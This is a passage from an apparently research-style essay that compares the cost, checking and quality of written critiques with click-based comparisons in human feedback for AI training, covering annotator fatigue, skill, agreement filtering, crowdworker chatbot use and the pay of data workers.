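Marking in schools offers another indirect comparison. In comparative judgement, teachers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and software turns their choices into a ranking. An article in Tes describes a school trial in which this took 20 to 30 seconds a script, while full marking took ten times as long. The two methods gave similar results, but comparative judgement made it harder to give individual feedback.

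The time saved by comparing scripts instead of marking them depends on how many comparisons each script needs. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement assessments, allows 300 judgements of 30 seconds each for a class of 30 in *How long does it take to assess one class's essays*. That comes to two and a half hours, half its figure for traditional marking. In Schools Week's *Teachers' time is being wasted on inconsistent marking methods*, comparative judgement took four minutes a script, while marking needed four teachers and eight minutes to be equally reliable.

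With long exam scripts, though, comparing takes longer than marking. *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, from the English exam board AQA, assumes that an examiner can mark four scripts or make eight paired decisions an hour. If each script appeared in 20 comparisons, a million scripts would take 1.25 million hours to compare, against 250,000 hours to mark once.

None of these sources measured how tired the teachers were, but the figures show how much work each method takes. For one class, a teacher either makes 300 near-identical decisions in two and a half hours or spends about ten minutes on each of 30 essays, which takes five hours. Comparing is more monotonous but takes half as long. With long scripts, comparing is slow as well, because someone has to read every script many times.

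### What fatigue adds to the cost

Fatigue raises the cost of feedback when a lab discards weak late-session work, pays for breaks, or keeps sessions short and so needs more people. In an invented example, an annotator finishes 20 critiques an hour throughout a four-hour shift. In the first hour 90% are usable, then 85%, 75% and 60% in the hours that follow. A paid 15-minute break after the second hour would fully restore the annotator.

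| Hour of work | Usable critiques, no break | Usable critiques, with break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 62 | 70 |
| Paid hours | 4 | 4.25 |
| Usable critiques per paid hour | 15.5 | 16.5 |

Without a break, each usable critique costs 16% more than it would if the annotator stayed fresh. This raises the checking multiplier from 1.11 in the first hour to 1.29 over the whole shift. The break saves more than it costs, and would still do so if it recovered four critiques instead of eight.

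Workers may bear some of these costs. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Tired annotators can't slow down under such limits, so fatigue is more likely to lead to errors. The survey doesn't separate clicking from writing.

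Fatigue changes the choice between critiques and comparisons only if it affects one more than the other. Suppose a comparison takes one minute and a critique three, as they roughly did in the experiment with Reddit summaries, so a fresh annotator takes three times as long to produce a usable critique as a usable comparison. If both decline as in the example without a break, the ratio stays at 3. It rises to 3.5 if only the critiques decline and falls to 2.6 if only the comparisons do.

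## What skill does a useful critique take, and how is its quality checked?

To write a useful critique, an annotator has to notice a fault, know the subject well enough to be sure it is a fault, and describe it so that a person or a model can fix it. Clicking requires only part of the first two skills and none of the third. Clicks are easier to check, because a laboratory can count how often annotators agree. Two good critiques of the same answer may have nothing in common, so someone usually has to read them to judge their quality.

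### Noticing, knowing and stating

In the chickpea example, an annotator can click on A with only a vague feeling that 20 minutes is too short. An annotator who writes a critique has to notice the cooking time, know that unsoaked chickpeas will still be hard after 20 minutes, and say what the answer should recommend instead. "The cooking advice is poor" would be true, but a model could learn little from it.

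A correct click may be a guess. Suppose an annotator spots the deciding fault in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. They will choose correctly 70% of the time, but could name the fault in only 40% of pairs if asked for critiques. A short test doesn't reliably separate skill from luck either, because someone who guesses on all of 20 test pairs has a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right.

Annotators can also judge an answer well and write nothing useful about it. Wang and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer3. A user typed only "Tourism marriage", and a model explained destination weddings. Two annotators called the answer mostly helpful, but one summarised it without naming a fault, while the other said that a bullet point about "unique experiences" was too generic to include. A third called it perfectly helpful. The three verdicts are close, but only the remark about the bullet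 point gives an editor anything to change. Many critiques from the model that the researchers trained on such data also suggested no improvement, and the researchers had to generate 16 to get about four that did.

### How experienced programmers did as critics

The best-known test of human critics is in OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.

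Human reviewers caught far fewer bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why contractors missed bugs, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The shortage of comments may reflect effort as much as ability, since a reviewer who has found one serious problem has little reason to keep looking.

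The human critiques were better in one respect, with many fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs. The researchers think some people could have beaten the models, and they describe the contractors as typical of those OpenAI used rather than the best available. The choice of bugs doesn't explain the result, because contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each new bug at least once in three attempts, which should have made the test harder for the models. On naturally occurring errors that a person had already caught, raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

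The models in this comparison are more than two years old, and newer ones are much stronger. The human results are less outdated, and they show that several years of experience and nearly an hour per item don't guarantee a thorough critique.

### Expertise has to be tested

More recent studies have compared experts with crowdworkers, who do small jobs through online platforms. These studies mostly collected labels rather than critiques, so they test whether people can notice a problem and have the knowledge to judge it, but not whether they can explain it in writing.

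Experts and crowdworkers can disagree widely even on a subject that seems to need no training. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups judged how much empathy replies showed. In 48% of the conversations where experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts contradicted each other in this way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowdworkers judged each conversation, because one dissenter is enough for a conversation to be counted.

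*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 US crowdworkers label 20 texts, half easy and half hard. The crowdworkers agreed with the study's reference human coders less often than language models did, on both kinds of text.

Asking people whether they are experts is a poor substitute for testing them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't. Local students with a background in the language scored 80.8%. The platform's question about expertise was probably too vague to identify people who had studied linguistics.

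*Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, required candidates to pass a test prepared by supervisors in each field before they could annotate. The project then needed only two annotators for each judgement that required expertise, compared with three to five for each judgement given to a general crowd. Testing annotators in advance can therefore reduce the cost of checking their work later.

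### Checking a click

The simplest check is to plant items with known answers. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), each bundle of 30 posts contained three that told the annotator which label to select. The researchers discarded a bundle if the annotator failed two of the three. This check catches annotators who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully without understanding the subject.

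The other common check is agreement between annotators. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who choose at random between A and B will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When four annotators compared the same 100 pairs of long answers, CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47, which they call moderate agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the annotators chose answers A and B equally often, a kappa of 0.47 means they agreed on 73.5% of pairs.

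Other unfiltered comparisons give similar results. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of answers. Two students judged each pair and could choose "no preference". They made the same choice 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). The students also rated the same answers one at a time, and these ratings matched their own choices in only 60% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Students reversed their preference in 12% of cases.

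Published datasets often report much higher agreement, partly because their makers discard disagreements. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA dataset of ratings, kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, kept the three closest ratings for each answer, and had the vendor review the work and remove unreliable annotators. Dropping the answers on which people still disagreed raised it to 0.791. The final dataset left out about half of the ratings.

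In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for comparisons. This measure of agreement penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They too kept the three closest judgements out of three to five and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. This filter raises agreement even if the annotators have no skill. If five annotators chose between only two options, at least three would have to agree, so keeping the closest three would give perfect agreement even if all five guessed. The real scale had six steps, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

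High agreement may also mean that annotators have missed the same thing. McAleese and colleagues looked at ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor working without help gave a much lower rating in only 6% of cases. Among answers where CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor who reviewed its critique gave a much lower rating in 24% of cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only flagged answers, but they suggest that a second reviewer without help misses many of the faults that the first one missed.

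### Checking a critique

Agreement between annotators works even less well as a quality check for written feedback. One annotator might point out that the chickpea answer doesn't mention soaking, and another might say that it should tell the user how to test for softness. Both are right, but a program comparing their words would find little overlap.

In CH-Wang and colleagues' highlighting study, annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but had negligible agreement on which passages to mark and why. The researchers treat this as variety rather than error, because the instructions didn't ask annotators to mark every fault, and the annotators might well have endorsed each other's marks if asked. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by asking them.

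*JuICE* (2026), a test of whether AI judges can spot cultural errors, did include that step. Its 44 annotators came from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two people from the relevant country independently highlighted errors in each answer, explained them and rated their severity. Each then reviewed the errors the other had found and errors that AI models had proposed. An error entered the dataset only if every human reviewer accepted it. This rule keeps out mistaken complaints but also drops real errors that only one person recognises.

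Another approach, used by McAleese and colleagues, is to plant a fault and see whether the critic finds it. Their raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug. Someone has to create the faults, and the method measures only what a critic catches. A critic who complains about everything would score well, so raters also have to look for false and trivial claims.

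### How NVIDIA checked the critiques in HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues used a less laborious method for HelpSteer3, comparing the critiques' opening verdicts instead of their text. Three to five annotators critiqued two answers to each request, and those working on technical tasks needed a relevant background. Annotators read the answers one after the other and could revise both critiques before submitting them, which the researchers say discouraged harsh criticism of minor issues.

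The researchers then kept the three critiques with the closest verdicts. If those still differed too much, for example because one annotator found an answer perfectly helpful and another only slightly helpful, they dropped the task. Before training the editor model, they also removed critiques that called an answer perfect. Finally, they used a language model to find critiques that the human editors had apparently ignored, and removed those too.

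This procedure is practical for tens of thousands of answers, but it checks only the verdict, not the reasons for it. All three critiques of the tourism answer passed the filter, including the one that summarised the answer without naming a fault. A critique could also pass if it supported the usual verdict with a false claim.

The filter may also remove the best critic. Wang and colleagues looked at early examples and found that outliers tended to be mistaken, which is reasonable for ordinary requests but less so for subtle faults. Suppose five annotators each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a subtle fault, and those who notice it give a lower verdict than the rest, who all agree. At least one person will notice the fault in 67% of cases. But unless three or more notice it, the filter will keep three who didn't, so the lower verdict will survive in only 6% of cases. A laboratory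 that wants to find rare, serious faults should have someone read the outliers before discarding them.

The researchers also skipped requests that needed answers of more than 2,000 words or came with more than 4,000 words of input, because these would have taken annotators more effort than the contracts covered.

### Annotators who use chatbots anyway

Both vendors for HelpSteer3 took measures to stop annotators from using chatbots. An annotator paid per item has a reason to use one, since a chatbot can write a fluent critique in seconds. Estimates of how often people do this range from 1% to more than 80%, depending on the platform, the task and the method of detection.

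Early estimates of how many crowd workers use language models came from a task that suited chatbots well, summarising the abstracts of medical papers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used one. A few weeks later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at around 30% on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. The estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Of 31 workers whose summaries gave clear signs of a chatbot, only 11 admitted using one.

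Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, judging mainly by how people typed and pasted. They could not confirm these suspicions.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% had used it on a submission at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. These figures exclude other chatbots, which most of the workers also used.

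The 1% figure is probably too low for written critiques. Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot use was more common in submissions that took longer and paid more, as critiques usually do. They also point out that use can be low overall but high on particular tasks, such as summaries. Workers also use chatbots for click-based tasks; more than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. All these studies cover crowdsourcing platforms rather than the vendors that supply AI laboratories, whose rates could be higher or lower.

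Detecting responses written by language models remains unreliable. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed responses written by language models, usually because the style seemed artificial or the worker had finished unusually fast. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a commercial detector classed all 456 comments from a Prolific survey as human, which could mean either that nobody had used a chatbot or that the detector missed those who had.

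Records of typing and pasting reveal cheating better than the text alone, and Xu and Malkin recommend collecting them. Blocking paste makes cheating harder but removes one of the best signs of it, and in their study it led to worse responses on Mechanical Turk. Workers also risk little by cheating. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had an available payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

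A chatbot's critique may be good. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, summaries that appeared to come from a language model kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, against 31% for human ones. But a laboratory that wanted an AI critique could generate one directly for far less money. The apparently AI-written summaries also resembled each other more than the human ones did. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, their verdicts may match for that reason alone, and a filter based on agreement would keep them.

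### The checking multiplier

All of this checking takes paid time, which the checking multiplier adds to the cost per item. With one annotator per item and one planted check for every nine real items, the multiplier is only 1.1. Having several people do the same work raises it much further.

Suppose a comparison takes 5 minutes and a critique of one answer takes 10. Four annotators do each task, and the laboratory keeps the three closest judgements. Software checks the comparisons, while a reviewer spends 3 minutes on each critique. The laboratory discards 10% of tasks because of disagreement. It merges the three clicks into one label but keeps the three critiques as separate training examples, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained their critic.

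| | Comparison | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's time | 5 min | 10 min |
| Time for four annotators | 20 min | 40 min |
| Reviewer's time | 0 min | 12 min |
| Total per accepted task | 22.2 min | 57.8 min |
| Accepted items per task | 1 | 3 |
| Paid time per accepted item | 22.2 min | 19.3 min |
| Checking multiplier | 4.4 | 1.9 |

Critiques need more checking than comparisons but have the lower multiplier, because extra annotators produce extra critiques, whereas for comparisons they only make one label more reliable. This advantage depends on the three critiques containing different points. If they all contain the same point and the laboratory counts them as one item, the multiplier is 5.8.

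Checking fewer critiques would save some of this time. At OpenAI, more experienced staff checked a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks when the contractors were rating critiques. Reviewing only 14% of the critiques in the example would lower the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.5. Using two tested specialists instead of four annotators, and keeping and reviewing both critiques, would lower it to 1.4. The time saved would offset part of the specialists' higher pay.

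HelpSteer2 suggests that real projects can need more checking than this. About half of its ratings were discarded, so the multiplier was at least 2 for each rating kept. At least two people also reviewed every rating. Two reviews, each taking a quarter as long as the rating, would have raised the multiplier to 3.

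## What are people paid, and what does one critique cost?

In late 2026, companies that hire people to train AI advertised hourly pay from $12 for video raters to $400 for a civil rights lawyer. At more typical rates, a critique as short as those in the Reddit experiment costs between $0.76 and about $9 in pay, and a comparison costs between $0.26 and about $3. Pay seems to depend more on the subject than on whether the job involves writing. A laboratory therefore pays a much higher hourly rate for critiques only if it would otherwise have had a generalist compare the answers.

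### Advertised pay

The broadest figures come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects openings from 60 recruitment platforms. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* page gave a median of $60 for coding work. One of the coding jobs closest to writing critiques, *Coding Expert, AI Trainer*, paid up to $100 for grading the failures of AI coding agents, such as missed edge cases and weak tests.

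AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' median rates for law and for medicine and nursing over the four weeks to 4 December. The medians ranged from $20 to $141 for law and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing.

Individual job openings show roughly what general rating pays. The recruitment platform micro1 offered $12 to $15 an hour in AITraining.jobs' *AI Video Evaluator*, while another platform offered $15 to $38 for evaluating chat and search results. A third opening, listed beside AITraining.jobs' *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert*, offered $40 to $70 for evaluating prompts and responses. This third job is probably the closest to comparing or criticising a chatbot's answers.

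The best evidence on pay for writing work comes from journalism. Dzieza (2026), in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them joined the data vendor Mercor after seeing copywriting jobs advertised starting at $45 an hour.

| Kind of work | Advertised hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| General rating | $12–15, $15–38 and $40–70 | Three single openings |
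| Writing | From $45 | One advertisement, reported in March 2026 |
| Coding | $60, typically $35–140 | Median of 221 distinct rates |
| Law | $20–141 | Lowest and highest platform medians |
| Medicine and nursing | $37–180 | Lowest and highest platform medians |

Headlines tend to feature higher rates than these. The $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. It also lists $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports $1,000 for some workers. Few annotators are likely to earn such rates, given a median of $50.

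Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the kind of work. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the combined category of law, medicine and finance, the median advertised pay was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Because these gaps are so wide, comparing one advertisement for writing with one for rating provides very little evidence of what writing itself is worth.

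### What workers actually earn

An advertised rate does not guarantee any hours of work. Pulitzer Center reporters counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from the platform Mindrift between March and July 2025. Many workers there said they waited weeks or even months for tasks after joining.

The job board's figures have other weaknesses. They don't show how many people got each job or how many hours they worked, and some openings had been online for nine months. Of the 350 coding jobs, 54 had no listed rate. AITraining.jobs may also earn a commission when someone signs up through its links, which gives it a reason to make the work look attractive.

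US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Median hourly pay was $14.60 for part-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $21 for full-time employees.

The $15 survey figure and the $50 advertised figure aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't show that the advertisements exaggerate pay threefold. The survey ran from April to July 2025, well before these advertisements, and covered many search raters and content moderators, while the job board lists many specialist roles. The organisers also recruited through social media and worker networks, after a pilot with union members, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, $15 is the best figure available here for US generalist pay.

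Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits three more hours without pay makes $13.59 an hour overall. With eight unpaid hours, that falls to $11.76. In the survey, 26% of workers waited more than eight hours a week, although some of that waiting was paid.

Workers also often train without pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says they mostly have to train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. An older study covered by TIME found that 250 workers on five platforms spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid work, including looking for jobs, applying for them and taking tests. Counting those hours, they earned an average of $2.15 an hour. The workers came from many countries, so that wage is no guide to US pay, but the same share of unpaid time would reduce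 an advertised $50 an hour to $36.60.

People may also leave some of their working time unrecorded because of deadlines. Dzieza describes a screenwriter who switched off Mercor's time-tracking software while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its target. A retail expert saw the target for one kind of task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If someone on $50 an hour still needed eight hours but could bill only three and a half, they would earn about $22 for each hour worked.

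A laboratory or vendor that estimates the cost of critiques from recorded hours will underestimate how long careful writing takes, because people do some of the work off the clock. It may also get worse writing. The retail expert dealt with the shorter deadline by asking chatbots for help, which Mercor forbids.

### From generalists to specialists

Early data companies mostly hired cheap crowd labour in developing countries. According to gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, Mercor was among the first to recruit highly skilled US professionals and pay them well. It started in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers and moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. By 2025, investors valued it at $10 billion.

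Several later events fit this trend. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 people from its annotation team. The company was cutting back on generalist annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025. PYMNTS reports that experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific by October 2026, though without an earlier figure it is hard to say how fast that share has grown.

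Companies still hire generalists, but some now earn less. In late 2025, about 5,000 people worked on a Mercor project for Meta, tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In early November, Mercor ended the project and invited them to join a new one. Workers told Dzieza that the new project was exactly the same job for $16 an hour. That was below the minimum wage in California, where some of them lived. Mercor treats its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage.

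### Did written feedback cause the shift?

The argument that prose raises costs is that specialists now do a lot of writing. Dzieza found people writing difficult requests, ideal answers, rubrics and step-by-step explanations of how they reached an answer. Many of these tasks take hours. If written feedback needs people who know the subject and can explain it, a move from clicks to prose should raise demand for specialists.

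But generalists were writing long before the shift. The people who trained the first version of ChatGPT wrote examples of good answers as well as grading the model's answers. Specialists also do work that needs little or no writing. The lawyers in JudgmentBench only clicked and scored, and the experts in GDPval had to know their occupations just to rank the work, whatever they wrote afterwards. Writing can't be the whole explanation if laboratories also need experts for comparisons.

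Harder tasks explain more of the cost. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a linguist, had spent a year writing rubrics for requests that the model could not yet handle. Late in 2025, the model began to find the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The format of the work had stayed the same, but the model had learned what the linguist could teach it. The linguist went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at most, and the project ended. By then, platforms were looking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

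Automated rating also played a part, and it may explain why so much of the new writing is rubrics. Dzieza reports growing concern around the start of 2025 that training on human grades made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Coding was the exception, because software can check whether a program works. AI companies then paid professionals to write detailed criteria that would allow similar automatic checks in other fields. Here automation increased the demand for prose as well as reducing the need for people to click.

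The weak job market also helped Mercor fill its projects with laid-off lawyers, designers and scientists, who had few alternatives. In August 2025, the job platform Handshake said that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year and that each received 26% more applications.

This evidence suggests that harder tasks created most of the demand for specialists, and that automated grading turned much of their work into writing. To isolate the effect of writing on pay, a study would have to compare pay for clicking and writing in the same field, on the same platform and at the same level of experience. Without that comparison, we shouldn't attribute the whole difference between $15 and $60 to writing critiques.

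### What the laboratory pays

The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its gross revenue. A laboratory would therefore pay $1.43 to $1.67 for each dollar a worker receives, or $86 to $100 for an hour of work from a programmer who earns $60 an hour.

This is one vendor's average, and the split could differ between a large rating project and a search for a few rare specialists. The vendor's share probably does not change the relative cost of critiques and comparisons much, since the vendor adds it to both.

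Mercor's revenue also gives a partial view of what laboratories spend. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

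If contractors received 60% to 70% of the $614 million, Mercor paid them $368 million to $430 million, or $2.0 million to $2.4 million a day. This agrees with earlier disclosures, cited by Sacra, of daily payments above $2 million.

Judging by the same figures, each person seems to get little work. Sacra reports more than 30,000 contractors active each week and average expert pay above $85 an hour. Spread over 30,000 people and 26 weeks, the payments come to roughly $470 to $550 per person per week, or about six hours' work at $85. These figures may come from different dates, and generalists would have had to work more hours for the same money. But the estimate fits the accounts of workers who waited weeks for a few busy days.

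Estimates of total spending are much rougher. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites TIME for a figure of about $1 billion a year for each major laboratory. Dzieza counts about half a dozen companies that buy this kind of data in bulk, so if each spends that much, the total would be about $6 billion a year. Lu also cites a market estimate of $3.77 billion for all data collection and labelling in 2024. Both totals could be right, since they cover different years and may define human data differently, but neither is precise enough to show the share spent on critiques.

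Most of the risk in a contract falls on the workers. Typically, Dzieza writes, a laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry, and a vendor hires chemists to produce a batch of data. Work stops while the laboratory tests the batch and then asks for something slightly different. The new work takes longer than the vendor quoted for, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the deadlines. One worker's third project at Mercor required harder tasks in the same time as the first, for $8 an hour less.

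If written feedback takes longer than planned, the laboratory may not see the full cost at first. Lawsuits could change that. By March 2026, workers had brought three class actions against Mercor in six months, arguing that it wrongly treats them as independent contractors. Having to pay for overtime, breaks or waiting time would raise the price of every hour, for both clicks and critiques.

### The cost of one critique

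In the Reddit experiment, a comparison took 61.5 seconds and written feedback 182.5. Suppose a generalist makes the comparison for $20 an hour and a specialist writes the critique for $50:

- comparison: 61.5 / 3,600 × $20 = $0.34
- critique: 182.5 / 3,600 × $50 = $2.53

If three specialists each write a critique and the laboratory keeps only one, the cost rises to $7.60, 22 times the price of the comparison. The extra time multiplies the cost by 3.0, the higher wage by 2.5 and the checking by 3.

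Those wages are invented. The next table uses the survey's $15 median for general rating, the advertised $45 for writing and the $60 median for coding. It uses the highest platform medians for law ($141) and medicine ($180), so those rows are closer to a ceiling than to an average.

| Kind of work | Hourly pay | One comparison | One critique | Three critiques, one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rating | $15 | $0.26 | $0.76 | $2.28 |
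| Writing | $45 | $0.77 | $2.28 | $6.84 |
| Coding | $60 | $1.03 | $3.04 | $9.13 |
| Law | $141 | $2.41 | $7.15 | $21.44 |
| Medicine | $180 | $3.08 | $9.13 | $27.38 |

These figures are what workers receive. At Mercor's split, the laboratory would pay between $4.34 and $5.07 for the $3.04 coding critique. The table also assumes that every job takes as long as it did with summaries of about 22 words, which is unrealistic for a contract or a diagnosis.

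Within each row, a critique costs three times as much as a comparison, because the same person does both. Larger gaps appear only when the laboratory changes who does the work or how many people do it. The steps from the cheapest comparison to a triple-checked coding critique are:

| Step | Cost | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A generalist on $15 makes a comparison | $0.26 | |
| The generalist writes a critique instead | $0.76 | 3.0 |
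| A programmer on $60 writes it | $3.04 | 4.0 |
| Three programmers write one each and the laboratory keeps one | $9.13 | 3.0 |

The last critique costs 36 times as much as the first comparison, and the higher wage is the largest factor. Comparing the steps in dollars would be misleading because the amount each one adds depends on the order of the steps. The first step adds $0.50 and the last adds $6.09, although both multiply the cost by the same amount.

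The time factor is a cost of writing, at least for short texts. The wage factor is a cost of writing only if a generalist could have made the comparison reliably. If a generalist can't tell which of two programs is correct, the comparison needs a programmer too. In the Reddit experiment, the same annotators did both the comparing and the writing, so the wage factor was 1.

The factor of three for checking is the most doubtful, because it assumes that nobody checks the comparison. In the earlier worked example, the laboratory checked both, and the multiplier was 4.4 for comparisons and 1.9 for critiques. Applying those multipliers to the current wages changes the picture considerably:

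| Who does the work | Checked comparison | Checked critique | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist compares, programmer writes | $1.13 | $5.78 | 5.1 |
| Programmer does both | $4.51 | $5.78 | 1.3 |

A programmer's checked critique might therefore cost only 28% more than a programmer's checked comparison. But if the critiques of an answer all make the same point, the multiplier rises to 5.8 and the critique costs $17.64, 3.9 times as much as the comparison.

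Longer material narrows the gap further. At the job board's median of $50 an hour, the 419-second comparison in the highlighting study by CH-Wang and colleagues would cost $5.82, and the 455-second full procedure would cost $6.32. However, the extra 50 cents would not buy a full critique.

For professional work, paying an expert to read can cost far more than paying them to write. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, including writing their justifications. At Mercor's average of $85 an hour, the expert earns $154 and the laboratory pays $221 to $257. If the justification took 20 of those minutes, as in the earlier illustration, it accounts for $28 of the expert's pay and the comparison for the other $126.

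How carefully people read can matter more than any of this. At $141 an hour, a 1.92-minute comparison like those in JudgmentBench would cost $4.51, while 109 minutes of a lawyer's time would cost $256. The tasks were very different, but a laboratory that pays the lower price may also be getting less careful reading.

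## Does a critique improve a model enough to repay its price?

A critique can improve a model enough to justify its cost, and the evidence is strongest when a critique costs little more than a comparison. In an experiment that gave both methods nearly the same annotation time, detailed feedback produced a better model than comparisons did. Nobody appears to have shown that a critique costing seven times as much as a click improves a model as much as seven clicks do.

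### How much a click can tell

Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so a comparison without ties carries at most one bit. It carries less if annotators make mistakes. If A and B are equally likely to be the better answer and an annotator picks correctly with probability p, the click carries

information = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

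H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the click. In the Reddit experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had 17 annotators compare summaries of ten posts that the researchers had also judged. The annotators made the same choice as the researchers 81% of the time. Treating the researchers' choices as correct gives

H(0.81) = 0.81 × 0.304 + 0.19 × 2.396 = 0.70,

so each click carries about 0.30 bits. Ten posts are a small sample, but the figure fits the other evidence from the same test. Two people who are each right 81% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, should agree on 69% of pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on 70%.

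Asking more people about the same pair is an inefficient way to gather information. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right 91% of the time and provide 0.55 bits, whereas three annotators who each judged a different pair would provide 0.90 bits in total.

A click also adds less information when its result is easy to predict. If a reward model already gives A a 90% chance of being better, a click from the same annotator adds only 0.11 bits. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items with hidden quality scores. One method paired items at random, as RLHF usually does, and another favoured pairs whose result was hard to predict. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to surpass what the second method achieved with fewer than 2,500. The advantage could be much smaller in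 practice, because the simulation reused the same 100 items, while a laboratory wants judgements on thousands of different requests. The second method also must wait for each round of results before choosing the next pairs.

### Why length is a poor measure of a critique

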